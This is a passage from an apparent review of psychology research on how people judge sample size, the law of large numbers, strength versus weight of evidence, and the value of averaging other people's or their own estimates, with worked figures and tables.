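One exception is Evans and Pollard's experiment with bar graphs. In another, Evans and Dusoir gave 48 people 24 choices between two sets of coin tosses and asked which was better evidence that the coin was biased. Fifteen people used sample size in more than 20 of the choices, 22 ignored it in more than 20, and 11 were inconsistent. So even with one sample at a time, a large minority may think its size is irrelevant.

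Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer suggest that people answer questions about many samples badly because they mistake them for questions about the values within one sample. Sample size would then seem to matter little, since a day's births at the larger hospital are as mixed between boys and girls as a day's births at the smaller one, and heights vary about as much among 1,000 men as among 10. This would explain why the distributions people draw for the averages of large samples are as wide as those for small ones. A memory test by Arnold Well, Alexander Pollatsek and Susan Boyce (1990) also fits this explanation. They asked 21 people who had failed a problem about many samples to recall it, and 11 remembered a problem about one sample, while only 3 remembered the original correctly.

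People may also find the wording of problems about many samples harder to follow. Sedlmeier tried to rule this out by having participants watch on a computer screen as samples arrived and their averages were calculated. Participants given problems about many samples also saw the averages build up into a sampling distribution. They still solved only 39% of their problems, compared with 73% for those given problems about one sample. Each group had only 11 people.

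To explain where the intuition comes from, Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer point out that people estimate averages and proportions all the time, and that many cultures value the advice of old people, who have seen more cases. Few people outside statistics ever take repeated samples of the same size and compare their averages.

### How well the distinction holds

Mathematically, the two versions of the hospital problem are almost the same question. The expected number of qualifying days in a year is 365 times the chance that any one day qualifies, so the hospital with the higher chance on one day also has the higher expected count over the year. The distinction between the versions is therefore a claim about psychology, and it depends on how the researchers worded and scored their questions.

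The number of options complicates these results. The participants in 1972 were not guessing, although a median of 33% is what guessing among three answers would produce. More than half chose "about the same", and only a fifth chose the smaller hospital. Reagan (1989) gave some people the hospital problem without the "about the same" option, and 75% of them chose the smaller hospital. Among those given all three options, 43% chose the smaller hospital and 49% chose "about the same".

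Part of this 32-point rise comes from guessing, since people who guess between two options are right half the time. If everyone who would have said "about the same" had tossed a coin, the score would have been about 67%. The remaining 8 points suggest that some of them had a weak inclination toward the right answer, which the third option had allowed them to ignore. A low score on the three-option problem therefore doesn't show that people have no idea which way sample size works.

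When this option is removed, people still do better on questions about one sample than on questions about many, but the difference is smaller. With two options, Evans and Dusoir found 55% and 70% correct answers on their questions about many samples, and 85% on both of their questions about one sample.

Well, Pollatsek and Boyce drew the same distinction but rejected it as an explanation of their results. They described two post offices where young men register for the draft and a clerk calculates their average height each day. Office A registers 25 men a day and office B registers 100. The national average is 5 ft 9 in. Some participants had to say which office would have more days in a year with an average of 6 ft or more. Others had to say which office's average yesterday was closer to the national average.

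These questions differ in more than the number of samples. The first concerns the tail of a distribution, where the smaller sample is the right answer, and the second concerns accuracy, where the larger sample is right. Someone who believes only that bigger is better would get the second right and the first wrong. Well and colleagues thought that most people have this partial understanding. In support of their view, people did comparatively well on questions about many samples when these concerned the centre of the distribution and not its tails. But the two hospital versions both concern the tail, and people still did better with one day than with a year, so the number of samples and whether the question concerns the tail probably both matter.

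Another flaw in the post office problem is that a daily average of 6 ft would be extremely rare at either post office. If men's heights have a standard deviation of 3 inches, the average of 25 men has a standard error of 0.6 inches. An average of 6 ft is then five standard errors above the national average, so post office A would record one about once in 10,000 years, and post office B practically never would. A participant who saw no reason to expect a difference over one year was wrong in theory but right about what the clerks would see. The question about accuracy does not have this problem, because the average of 100 men is closer to the national average than the average of 25 on about 70% of days.

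People can also undervalue sample size when they have a single sample. Kahneman and Tversky told 115 University of Michigan students, all of whom had taken a statistics course, that men average 5 ft 10 in and women 5 ft 4 in, with a standard deviation of 2.5 inches. They asked the students to imagine that an investigator had chosen one sex at random and drawn a sample from it. The students' median odds that the sample was male were 8 to 1 if it was one person of 5 ft 10 in, and 2.5 to 1 if it was six people averaging 5 ft 8 in.

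The six people are much stronger evidence. Their average has a standard error of about one inch, so it is two standard errors below the men's average and four above the women's. But the two samples differ in their averages as well as their size, so the students may have given sample size some weight, though not enough.

Jones and Harris (1982) used three sample sizes at once and found no difference between a question about one sample and a question about many. The evidence for the distinction is also uneven, because only six studies in the comparison of choice problems used single samples. The other 35 studies make it much less likely that the results of these six were a fluke. But they used different measures, so they are better evidence for the general claim that people notice sample size than for the size of the gap between 33% and 76%.

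### Later tests and replications

Scores on the hospital problem have continued to vary, with published solution rates ranging from 0% to 85%, according to Bruckmaier, Krauss and colleagues (2021) in *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*. They describe an attempt to separate the causes, which found that people do better when the larger sample is many times the size of the smaller one, when the deviation from the expected share is as large as possible, and when the larger sample comes first in the list of answers.

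The 242 participants in that experiment were training to be mathematics teachers. Each answered several versions of the problem, and they solved only 32% of those they saw first but 54% overall. The most helpful version was about days on which all the babies are boys. The chance of such a day is 1 in 32,768 with 15 births and about 1 in 35 trillion with 45, and people can see that 45 boys in a row are less likely than 15 without knowing about standard errors. People who had solved this version also did better on later problems with less extreme numbers. They seem to have known something relevant that they did not think of when the problem used the usual 60%.

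Bruckmaier and colleagues gave a slightly altered hospital problem to 2,643 school students in Luxembourg, mostly aged 16 to 18, and 10% solved it. The students had to mark each of three statements as right or wrong, so this figure is not directly comparable with results from versions where people choose one of three answers. Success had little connection with ability, which is more informative than the 10% figure. Success correlated at 0.09 with mathematical skill, 0.05 with general intelligence and zero with reading skill.

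Researchers repeated nine of Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 problems in a preregistered experiment with 623 online participants and reproduced the original result for eight. In 2023 PCI RR, a service that reviews research plans before scientists collect their data, accepted a plan by Hong and Feldman to repeat problems from the 1971 paper on small numbers. The review *How do students reason about statistical sampling with computer simulations?* lists recent studies from Ghana, Serbia, Belgium and the United States in which students and trainee teachers made the same mistake of judging samples by representativeness. It also concludes that people correctly believe larger samples are generally more accurate. The two findings are compatible if, as Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer argued, people do hold this belief but it is too simple for some questions.

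### Whether instruction helps

Kahneman and Tversky thought people could learn the correct rule about sample size, "perhaps even with little difficulty", but would not apply it when left to themselves. They also doubted that knowing the rule was enough, because research psychologists with years of statistical training still underestimated the effect of sample size in their own work.

In 1986, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett tested whether short laboratory sessions could teach people to reason statistically. They explained the law of large numbers to some people and showed others how to apply it to worked examples. Everyone then answered questions about everyday events, and the researchers scored whether their explanations drew on statistical ideas. Both methods led people to use these ideas more often and better. People who had studied examples from one area improved just as much in areas the examples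 had not covered, so they had evidently learned a general rule.

The benefit also extended outside the laboratory. Fong and colleagues telephoned students on a statistics course for an apparent survey about sports, and found that they used statistical reasoning more after the course than at its start. This is good evidence that teaching changes how people think about small samples in daily life. But the researchers scored students' explanations, whereas the hospital problem tests whether people choose the right hospital.

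Practical experience can help with choices too. In Jones and Harris's study, people who had first handled a box like Piaget and Inhelder's gave about twice as many correct answers to the later problems. Bishop, Thompson and Parker, in *Can we shift belief in the 'Law of Small Numbers'?*, used plots of samples of different sizes to train 100 people from science and social science. Participants became better at judging whether two samples came from the same population, but only 38% reported having learned to wait for larger samples before answering. Others may have improved without noticing why, or by learning something else about the task.

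### The question an advice-taker faces

A judge who receives the average guess of three people has a single sample and needs to know how close its average is likely to be to the truth. People answer this kind of question well. It fits Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer's explanation because it concerns one sample, and Well and colleagues' explanation because it concerns accuracy. The judge doesn't have to estimate how often such averages would be badly wrong over a year.

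In the case of the stranger's photograph, she would only have to recognise that the average of three guesses is likely to be closer to the stranger's real age than one person's guess. If everyone's errors are independent, unbiased and normally distributed, the average of three is closer two times in three, and the average of a hundred is closer 94% of the time. The evidence from single samples suggests that most people should expect the average to be closer, at least if they think of guesses about a face as they think of balls in a box.

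Judges who take advice face a harder task than these problems in one respect. A participant choosing between post offices sees both sample sizes side by side and only has to say which is better, whereas a judge usually sees one group at a time and has to decide how far to move toward its advice.

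## Experiments that measure beliefs about samples in numbers

Picking the right post office shows that someone knows the direction of the sample-size effect, but not how large she thinks it is. To measure that, researchers ask people for numbers. In a prediction task, people know the source, such as a fair coin, and state how likely each possible result of a sample is. In an inference task, they see a sample and state how sure they are about its source. Probability theory gives the correct answer in both cases, so researchers can calculate how far off people are. A judge needs a belief of this kind to decide how far to move toward a group's advice.

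### The same distribution for every sample size

Kahneman and Tversky included a prediction task in the 1972 paper that introduced the hospital problem. They told some people that a region had 10 births a day, others that it had 100 and others that it had 1,000. They then asked on what percentage of days the number of boys would fall in each of eleven ranges. With 1,000 births, the lowest range was up to 50 boys and the highest was more than 950.

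Each birth works like a fair coin toss, so the standard error of the share of boys among n births is 50/√n percentage points. The median answers in the table come from *A Model of Non-Belief in the Law of Large Numbers* (Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond, 2014).

| Births a day (n) | True spread of the share of boys | Correct chance of 45–55% boys | Median answer | Correct chance of 75–85% boys | Median answer |
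|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 25% | about 20% | 4% | about 5% |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 73% | about 20% | 3 in 10 million | about 5% |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | over 99% | about 20% | practically nil | about 5% |

People's answers were nearly right for 10 births, but they gave almost the same answers for 1,000. They thought that on one day in twenty, about 800 of 1,000 babies would be boys.

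Sedlmeier's 1994 experiments included a similar task, in which 55 people drew the distribution of average heights in samples of 20 Israeli soldiers and in samples of 200. Averages from the larger samples should vary less than a third as much as those from the smaller ones, but for every category of height the median difference between the two drawings was zero. Another 56 people drew the distribution of individual heights among 20 soldiers and among 200. Those two drawings should look alike, and they did, but they were also virtually identical to the drawings of averages. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer take this as support for their view that people confuse averages with individual values.

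They found only one study in which people's distributions changed with sample size. In that study, Peterson, DuCharme and Edwards (1968) had people work with samples of three, five or eight poker chips instead of written descriptions. Groups of advisers are often about that small, so the finding that people ignore sample size between 10 and 1,000 may not apply to such groups.

### How the answer categories affect the answers

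Some of the pattern comes from the way researchers ask, because people tend to spread their percentages evenly over whatever categories they are given. In 1976, Olson asked about a sample of 100 births but used narrow categories: fewer than 46 boys, each number from 46 to 54, and more than 54. The median answer for the lowest category was 3%, although the correct figure is 18%. The lowest of the original categories has a probability of practically zero, and the median answer for it was 1%.

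Benjamin, Moore and Rabin (2018), in *Biased Beliefs About Random Samples*, tried to separate this effect from what people believe. They tested 104 customers at a food court in Pittsburgh and then 308 students at Berkeley. A computer had simulated a million sets of 10 coin flips and a million sets of 1,000, plus a million sets of a million flips for the students. Participants estimated what percentage of the sets had various numbers of heads, and accurate answers improved their chance of winning money.

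With the eleven ranges from 1972, the customers thought 19% of the sets of 1,000 flips had between 451 and 549 heads. When the researchers offered three ranges instead, the same people said 40%. The students' averages were 34% and 41%, respectively. The correct figure is 99.8%, so the choice of ranges matters a lot but can't account for an error this large.

A better test uses categories that are about equally likely. People's habit of spreading percentages evenly then pulls their answers toward the right one, so any remaining error must come from their beliefs.

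| Heads in 1,000 flips | 0–487 | 488–496 | 497–503 | 504–512 | 513–1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 21.5% | 20% | 18% | 20% | 21.5% |
| Average answer | 26% | 12.5% | 21% | 13.5% | 27% |

Participants overestimated the chance of results at both ends of the range, as people would if they did not believe that large samples settle near 50%. They also overestimated the chance of results in the middle. These were mostly different people, since 48% overestimated both ends, 50% overestimated the middle, and only 5% did both.

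For 10 flips, the categories closest to equally likely were 0–3, 4, 5, 6 and 7–10 heads, with correct probabilities of 17%, 21%, 25%, 21% and 17%. The students' average estimates were 16%, 18%, 32%, 18% and 16%, which were close to right except that they expected an exact tie too often. Benjamin and colleagues concluded that people have reasonably accurate beliefs about samples of 10, and that the earlier evidence of error at that size came largely from the categories used.

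Averages can also hide errors. When the students divided a million flips among three equally likely categories, their average answers were essentially correct. But only 14% put roughly a third in each category, while 44% favoured the middle and 44% favoured both ends.

### A model of the disbelief

Benjamin, Rabin and Raymond call this error "non-belief in the Law of Large Numbers" and model it with an imaginary person, Barney. Barney knows that a coin is fair, but he reasons as if each sample had its own rate of heads, perhaps 57% for one and 41% for the next. These rates, called subjective rates in the model, are centred on 50%, so he is right on average. Given a sample's rate, he calculates the chances of each result correctly.

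In a very large sample, the share of heads has to come close to the subjective rate. Barney's uncertainty about the share of heads in a million tosses is therefore the same as his uncertainty about the rate, and more tosses can't reduce it. He thinks a fair coin might produce a lopsided result in any sample, however large, not that the coin itself is biased.

Benjamin and colleagues quantify this by assuming that the subjective rates follow a beta distribution, one of a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. A parameter ψ (psi) sets how tightly the rates cluster around the true one, so a larger ψ brings Barney's beliefs closer to the correct ones. From the published experiments, they estimate that ψ lies between 7 and 15.

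If the true rate is θ, the subjective rate has variance θ(1 − θ)/(ψ + 1). Write ρ for 1/(ψ + 1). The draws in a sample scatter around the subjective rate, and this adds θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ)/n to the variance of the sample's share. The total is

θ(1 − θ)[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

This is the formula for the variance of an average when advisers' errors correlate at ρ, with θ(1 − θ) in place of σ². Barney's beliefs about independent tosses are as spread out as correct beliefs about correlated tosses would be, with a correlation of 0.125 when ψ is 7 and 0.0625 when ψ is 15. Tosses in the same sample share a subjective rate, just as advisers may share a misleading source.

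| Tosses of a fair coin | True spread | Barney's spread (ψ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 points | 50 points |
| 3 | 28.9 points | 31.4 points |
| 10 | 15.8 points | 21.3 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 15.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 15.2 points |

Barney is right about a single toss and nearly right about three. He expects the share of heads to vary as much in 100 tosses as it really does in 10, and the spread he expects hardly changes in larger samples. He would expect about 24% of very large samples to have between 45% and 55% heads, close to the 20% that people gave in 1972.

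The model fits less well in two places. It implies a spread a third too wide at 10 tosses, where the later experiments found people's estimates of the spread roughly right. It also assumes that people's beliefs centre on the true rate, but when Kahneman and Tversky gave participants a rate of 80%, the distributions participants drew averaged about 60%. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge this and attribute it to a separate bias.

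### What Barney learns from data

A person with Barney's beliefs learns too little from large samples. Suppose a coin lands heads either 60% or 40% of the time, and both are equally likely at first. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given evidence, each head multiplies the odds on the 60% coin by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After six heads and four tails, the odds are 1.5² = 2.25 to 1, a probability of 69%. The table extends this calculation to larger samples and compares the results with what Barney would conclude if ψ were 10.

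| Tosses, 60% of them heads | Correct probability of the 60% coin | Barney's probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 57% |
| 10 | 69% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.97% | 68% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 69% |

Barney's confidence rises with sample size but soon levels off. Even an infinite sample would leave him only 69% sure, which is as sure as a correct reasoner is after ten tosses. If he had started out thinking the 40% coin more than 2.25 times as likely, he would keep favouring it even against overwhelming evidence. The gap between him and a correct reasoner shrinks when the coins differ more. With rates of 80% and 20%, a large sample would make him 99.98% sure.

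Barney also has little reason to pay for more data. Benjamin and colleagues imagine him choosing between a Volvo and a Lada. He can ask a friend, or pay more for a magazine that has surveyed thousands of owners. A correct reasoner knows that the survey will leave almost no doubt about which car to choose, while Barney expects to remain unsure after reading it. So at some prices the correct reasoner buys the magazine and Barney asks the friend. For samples of intermediate size, Barney may be willing to pay either more or less than the correct reasoner, because he also overestimates the chance of a lopsided result that would settle the question.

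Barney's conclusions depend on how he groups the evidence. If he sees 12 heads and 8 tails and treats the 20 tosses as one sample, he gives the 60% coin a probability of 64%. If he treats them as two samples of 10, each with six heads, he gives it 70%. If he revises his belief after every toss, he reaches the correct answer, 84%, because he makes no mistake about samples of one. By the same reasoning, a judge who hears three advisers one after another might learn more than a judge who receives only their average. Benjamin and colleagues found very little evidence on how people actually group information, and that evidence is mixed.

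### Expecting too much from small samples

People who believe in the law of small numbers seem to make the opposite mistake, expecting even a short run of tosses to look balanced. Benjamin, Moore and Rabin looked for both mistakes in the same people. They asked how often a run of heads continues. After nine heads in a row, the customers' average estimate for another head was 32%. The students' average was 35% for sets of 10 flips. The median answer was 50%, which is correct, and 44% of the students gave it every time. A large minority seem to have thought that tails were due, which is the gambler's fallacy.

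People's beliefs about the next toss are logically inconsistent with their beliefs about the total number of heads. If a tail is twice as likely as a head after nine heads, then sets of 10 flips with nine heads should be at least 20 times as common as sets with ten, since the tail could fall in any of ten places. But when the same people estimated the number of heads in 10 flips directly, customers' answers implied a ratio of only 2.3 and students' answers a ratio of 1.6, while the correct ratio is 10. Part of the shortfall is due to splitting the possible totals into eleven categories, but no single theory about the coin would explain both sets of answers. People seem to use different intuitions for the next toss and for the total.

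Another question shows that the algebra of correlated draws describes how wide people's distributions are, but not what they think about individual tosses. The researchers told students that five randomly chosen flips in a set had come up heads and asked how likely a sixth was to be heads. Someone who believed that the flips in a set shared a tendency would take the five heads as a sign of more to come, but the students' average answer was 40% for sets of 1,000 and of a million.

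### The strength and weight of evidence

In these experiments' inference tasks, people sometimes conclude too little from a sample and sometimes too much. In the 1960s, Ward Edwards found that people who saw samples from an unknown source changed their minds too little. Kahneman and Tversky then found researchers who were too sure that a small study would replicate. Tversky (1990) proposed an explanation for both findings in *Decision Under Conflict*, based on experiments with Dale Griffin that they published in full in 1992.

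They distinguish between the strength of evidence and its weight. With coin tosses, strength is how lopsided the sample is, and weight is the number of tosses. The two should count equally. Three heads and no tails is as lopsided as a sample can be but very small, while 18 heads and 15 tails is larger but nearly even. Both samples have three more heads than tails, so they support the 60% coin equally, and each makes it 77% likely.

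Griffin and Tversky found that people pay too much attention to the strength of evidence, such as how extreme a proportion is, and too little to its weight, such as the sample size. People were overconfident when the proportion was extreme and the sample small, and underconfident when the proportion was moderate and the sample large. Edwards had mostly shown people large samples of moderate strength, whereas the researchers who expected results to replicate were thinking about fairly strong effects in small groups.

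The same pattern appeared when the evidence was not a random sample. Participants predicted how they and someone they had just met would each behave in a series of games in which two players can cooperate or betray each other. They were markedly overconfident about the stranger, of whom they had a clear impression based on very little evidence, and slightly underconfident about themselves.

Barney's disbelief explains only part of this. With ψ at 10, he would judge the 60% coin 57% likely after 18 heads and 15 tails. He would be underconfident, as Griffin and Tversky's participants were with large, nearly even samples. After three heads in a row he would say 74%, which is also slightly underconfident, whereas people tend to be overconfident about such samples. A second bias, such as belief in the law of small numbers, has to explain that overconfidence.

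The distinction applies closely to advice. A judge whose first estimate was 39 sees the same advice, 34, whether it comes from one person or three. The size of the group affects only the weight of the evidence, which people tend to neglect.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, studied how people respond to a single observation. They showed 500 people one card from one of two decks and asked how likely it was that the card came from each. The green deck had more spades than diamonds, and the purple deck had more diamonds than spades. They varied how uneven the decks were. If 52% of the green deck's cards are spades and 52% of the purple deck's are diamonds, a spade makes the green deck 52% likely. If both figures are 90%, a spade makes the green deck 90% likely.

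Almost everyone moved in the right direction, and on average they moved further when the card was stronger evidence, though not by enough. They moved too little when the figure was above 60%, as in most earlier research, and too far when it was below 60%. They treated very weak evidence as about twice as strong as it was, which in the 52% example would mean answering about 54%. Earlier experiments missed this because those that showed a single observation never used evidence weaker than 60%.

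According to Augenblick and colleagues, people can usually tell which way news should change their estimates but are unsure by how much, so they make a moderate change, which is too large for weak evidence and too small for strong evidence. In support of this explanation, the pattern was stronger among people who did worse on a reasoning test or had less practice at the task. It also appeared outside card games. The researchers gave 500 basketball fans scenarios from a hypothetical game and asked for each team's chance of winning. Fans changed their estimates too much after a basket in the first quarter, which is weak evidence of the result, and too little after a basket in the fourth.

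These errors can't come from disbelief in the law of large numbers, because Barney draws the right conclusion from a single observation. They suggest that people are generally reluctant to distinguish weak evidence from strong. A larger sample is stronger evidence, so if people respond to larger samples as they did to stronger cards, they should overreact to one observation and underreact to many. But this extension to sample size is a conjecture, because the experiment did not vary the number of cards.

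### Whether the disbelief could explain low trust in three advisers

None of these researchers applied Barney's beliefs to advice, so I infer the following from their numbers. Suppose the judge thinks of a group of advisers as Barney thinks of a sample. She believes that the group's guesses share an error that even a much larger group would not remove. Suppose also that her own error is unrelated to this shared error. The formula for correlated advisers, with ρ = 1/(ψ + 1), then gives the best weights in the table.

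| Judge | Weight on one adviser | Weight on three advisers | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct beliefs | 0.50 | 0.75 | 3 times |
| Disbelief with ψ = 15 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 2.7 times |
| Disbelief with ψ = 7 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.4 times |
| The judge who moves from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.5 times |

In the photograph example, a judge with this disbelief would finally estimate the stranger's age at between 35.4 and 35.5, compared with 35.25 for a judge with correct beliefs. The difference is only about two months because, with three observations, most of the uncertainty comes from ordinary scatter, which Barney understands. Disbelief of the measured size therefore can't explain why a judge would give three advisers hardly more weight than one.

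The increase in the odds would fall to 1.5 only if ρ were 0.5 and ψ were 1. A person with those beliefs would expect only 6% of very large samples from a fair coin to have between 45% and 55% heads, and would think samples of nearly all heads or nearly all tails more likely than evenly split ones. Typical answers in these experiments don't look like that.

The disbelief would have only slightly more effect on how judges treat large crowds. With ψ between 7 and 15, a judge with this disbelief would treat a crowd of any size as equivalent to at most 8 to 16 independent people, so she should still give its average a weight of about 0.9.

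The least well-supported part of this calculation is the value of ψ, which comes mostly from coins, births and similar events with two outcomes. People may have doubts about opinions that they do not have about coins. But their beliefs about random samples of three are close enough to correct that these beliefs would not explain why judges gave three advisers little more weight than one. Such judges might neglect the number of advisers when they decide how far to move their own estimates, as Griffin and Tversky's participants neglected the number of tosses, or they might not think of other people's estimates as a sample.

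## What people say about averaging other people's estimates

A judge's knowledge of coins and births helps her use advice only if she thinks of each person's guess as one observation, with an error that other guesses may offset. Several studies have looked at whether people think this way.

### The belief that averaging gives average accuracy

In four experiments in *Intuitions About Combining Opinions* (2006), Richard Larrick and Jack Soll tested their suspicion that people mistakenly expect the average of two judges' estimates to be no more accurate than the average judge.

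Suppose one person's guesses about ages miss by 6 years on average and another's miss by 8. Someone who mistakenly thinks that averaging guesses only averages their accuracy expects the average of the two guesses to miss by 7. If the two people's errors are independent, normally distributed and centred on the true age, it misses by only 5 on average, which is less than either person's guesses do.

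An answer of seven would be right only if both people always erred in the same direction. When one guesses too high and the other too low, the error of their averaged guess is less than the average of their two errors by exactly the size of the smaller error.

Larrick and Soll posed the problem in three experiments. Participants reasoned from summary data in the first, from specific instances in the second, and about averaging in general in the third. The mistake was common in all three. It became less common when participants saw or assumed that judges often bracketed the truth, and when the second experiment made bracketing easier to see.

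These results suggest that people do not usually think about the direction of errors unless something draws their attention to it. Summary figures often leave it out. If two people miss by 6 and 8 years on average, the average of their estimates could miss by anything from 1 to 7 years on average, depending on how often they err in opposite directions. The fourth experiment traced the mistake partly to faulty rules of inference and partly to difficulty in reasoning through the possible cases.

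Larrick and Soll also argued that everyday life offers few chances to learn that averaging helps. To notice the benefit, someone would have to find out the truth, work out an average they had not used and compare its error with each person's. The benefit would also often be small, as it was when students in Basel dated historical events, so expecting no improvement there would have been nearly right.

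The mistake matters more when a judge is taking advice. If she misses by 6 years on average and her adviser by 8, she will expect a compromise to make her estimate worse, so she will keep her own. Advice will seem worth following only if the adviser is more accurate than she is. If she applies the same reasoning to groups, she will expect the average of a hundred such advisers to miss by 8 years too, although it would miss by 0.8 if their errors were independent. She would then have no reason to give a hundred advisers more weight than one. But Larrick and Soll asked about two judges, and someone who gets that wrong may still believe that a hundred people are more accurate than one.

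### A few good judges or the whole crowd

People who distrust averages can look for the best judge instead, which may be a good idea even for someone who understands averaging. Suppose someone can ask five people to guess a stranger's age. Two have a typical error of 4 years, and the other three have a typical error of 12. Their errors are independent and unbiased. The table gives the typical error of the average.

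| Whose guesses she averages | If she knows who the good judges are | If she picks people at random |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 4.0 years | 9.6 years |
| Two people | 2.8 years | 6.8 years |
| All five | 4.3 years | 4.3 years |

She should average the two good judges if she knows who they are, and all five judges if she doesn't. Even one good judge is slightly more accurate than the average of all five. Preferring a few good judges can therefore come from sound reasoning about their records, so it isn't by itself evidence that someone misunderstands averaging. Preferring a single judge when she could average two equally good ones would suggest a misunderstanding.

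Albert Mannes, Soll and Larrick argued for such small groups in *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014). They proposed ranking people by past accuracy and averaging only the best performers' estimates, which worked well with professional economic forecasters. Soll told the Fuqua School of Business that the method is for cases where there might be 30, 40 or 100 people to ask. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* cites the same 2014 paper for the finding that averages typically beat one person's guess, even when that person has a very good record.

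Mannes and his colleagues also found in three experiments that participants favoured experts and disliked the average of a whole crowd, but were willing to average a few of the best judges. Some people may choose this because they understand that errors cancel and want to leave out the largest ones, while others may care only about expertise and be content with several experts instead of one. The preference doesn't show which reason is more common.

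### Variety and disagreement

Averaging estimates works best when people make different mistakes. In *Failing to see what you are a part of*, Hahn, Pilditch and Cruz used a numerical prediction task to test whether lay people know this, and whether they know that combining judgments helps at all. They found only an "equivocal trend" toward understanding the value of combining judgments, and no clear evidence that people understood the benefit of diversity. This fits with what Larrick and Soll found, but an unclear result in one task is weak evidence that people don't understand these benefits at all.

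People do value diversity in other circumstances. Soll, Larrick and Bruce Mei asked participants to imagine owning a retail company and having four consultants predict its value the following year. Some had consultants from four different fields, such as finance and operations, and others had four from the same field. Participants who saw only the consultants' expertise said they would rely more on the diverse group. Those who saw only the predictions were more willing to trust consultants who gave similar answers.

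People therefore seem to like the idea of diverse advisers but not the disagreement that diversity produces. Suppose each of four consultants misses the company's value by $10 million. If all four are too high, they agree, and their average is also off by $10 million. If two are too high and two too low, the high and low estimates are $20 million apart, but their average is exactly right. The owner sees the disagreement before she knows the true value, so the group with the more accurate average looks worse to her.

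Trusting agreement is sometimes reasonable. When advisers have worked separately and the owner doesn't know how good they are, close agreement is a sign that each of them is accurate. Agreement is poor evidence of accuracy when it comes from shared training and information. The participants who saw only predictions couldn't tell which kind of agreement they were seeing.

People seem to understand one threat to independence better, which is that they can influence an adviser by revealing their own opinion. Jessica Reif, Larrick and Soll had participants estimate the height of the Chicago Tribune building and then choose a question to ask when seeking a second opinion. Some questions revealed the participant's estimate, and 40% of participants chose one of these. Three quarters of those who wanted to look competent did so, compared with a quarter of those who wanted to avoid influencing the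 adviser.

### Talking together or answering alone

Advisers can also influence one another. Someone with a question for several people can let them discuss it and give one answer, or collect their answers separately. Richardson and Keil (2022), in *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion*, asked 360 people which they would choose. A third were adults, a third were about 8 years old and a third were about 10.

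Participants heard about Jack, who did not know the answers to eight questions. In the first experiment, he could ask five people to talk together and give him a single answer, or ask the same five to answer alone. In the other two, the choice was between a discussion among five people and separate answers from 50. Participants answered on a scale from 1, "definitely answering alone", to 4, "definitely talking together", so an average above 2.5 means that participants favoured discussion overall.

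Half of the questions in each experiment were puzzles, such as a small Sudoku. In the first two experiments, the other half were about popular preferences, such as most people's favourite fruit. In the third, they were hard questions about perception, such as judging from the sound of a shaken box whether it contained 30 or 40 marbles.

| Questions | Separate answers | Age about 8 | Age about 10 | Adults |
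|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | 5 | 3.11 | 3.19 | 3.45 |
| Puzzles | 50 | 3.28 | 3.28 | 3.15 |
| Easier puzzles | 50 | 3.08 | 3.22 | 2.95 |
| Popular preferences | 5 | 2.46 | 1.94 | 1.83 |
| Popular preferences | 50 | 2.05 | 1.57 | 1.28 |
| Hard perception | 50 | 2.80 | 2.44 | 2.11 |

For puzzles, every age group preferred the discussion, and raising the number of separate answers from 5 to 50 made no difference. This is sensible because anyone who solves a Sudoku can show the others that the answer is right, so a discussion can correct a mistaken majority. Fifty separate answers might include the right one, but Jack would have to recognise it himself.

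When the question was about popular preferences, the larger crowd made separate answers more attractive, and the effect did not differ between age groups. Even 8-year-olds, who had been undecided when both options involved five people, now preferred to ask 50. These questions resemble the test problems with balls and births, because the people who answer are a sample of the population Jack wants to know about. If most people like apples best, apples are the right answer by definition, so a participant could prefer 50 answers without expecting anybody's errors to cancel.

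The questions about perception are closer to ordinary advice, since the number of marbles in a box does not depend on what anyone thinks. Adults leaned toward 50 separate answers, the older children had no clear preference and the younger ones leaned toward discussion. Richardson and Keil suggest that young children underestimate the risk that people will sway one another in discussion when nobody can prove an answer. But participants could not choose five separate answers for these questions, so it is unclear whether the adults were attracted by the number of people or by their independence. Jack would also receive a list of answers, and nobody told participants he would average them.

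According to *The Social Psychology of the Wisdom of Crowds*, Solomon Asch's conformity studies in the 1950s left the impression that people conform too readily for collective judgment to be reliable. Studies of numerical estimates have found that discussion can either improve or reduce accuracy. Richardson and Keil describe one in which the average of four small groups' answers was more accurate than the average of 1,400 separate estimates. In Minson and Mueller's experiment, pairs who conferred were less accurate than the average of two people who had worked separately. So for numerical questions, neither discussing nor averaging separate estimates is a mistake in general.

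In another study that Richardson and Keil describe, adults predicted how well individuals, pairs and larger groups would do on a classic reasoning problem. They expected larger groups to do better than individuals, although they greatly underestimated by how much, and they expected pairs to do worse than individuals. Someone who thought of each extra person as another observation would not expect the second to do harm and the later ones to help. The participants may have been thinking about conversation, in which one person can easily talk another out of the right answer.

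### Averaging one's own guesses

People could have social reasons for not averaging their estimates with someone else's. They may doubt the other person's competence, or know the reasoning behind their own estimate but not the other person's. These explanations do not apply when both estimates are their own.

Averaging a person's first and second guesses can give a better estimate than the first guess alone. *Measuring the crowd within again* describes the experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler that made this well known. Participants answered eight general knowledge questions and then, without warning, were asked to give a second, different guess for each. The average of the two guesses was more accurate than a single guess, and the benefit was larger for a group who gave their second guesses three weeks later, presumably because they had forgotten more of their earlier reasoning.

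A second estimate from the same person helps much less than one from someone else, because a person tends to repeat her own mistakes. According to *Memory and truth*, Scott Fraundorf and Aaron Benjamin (2014) put the benefit at about a tenth as large.

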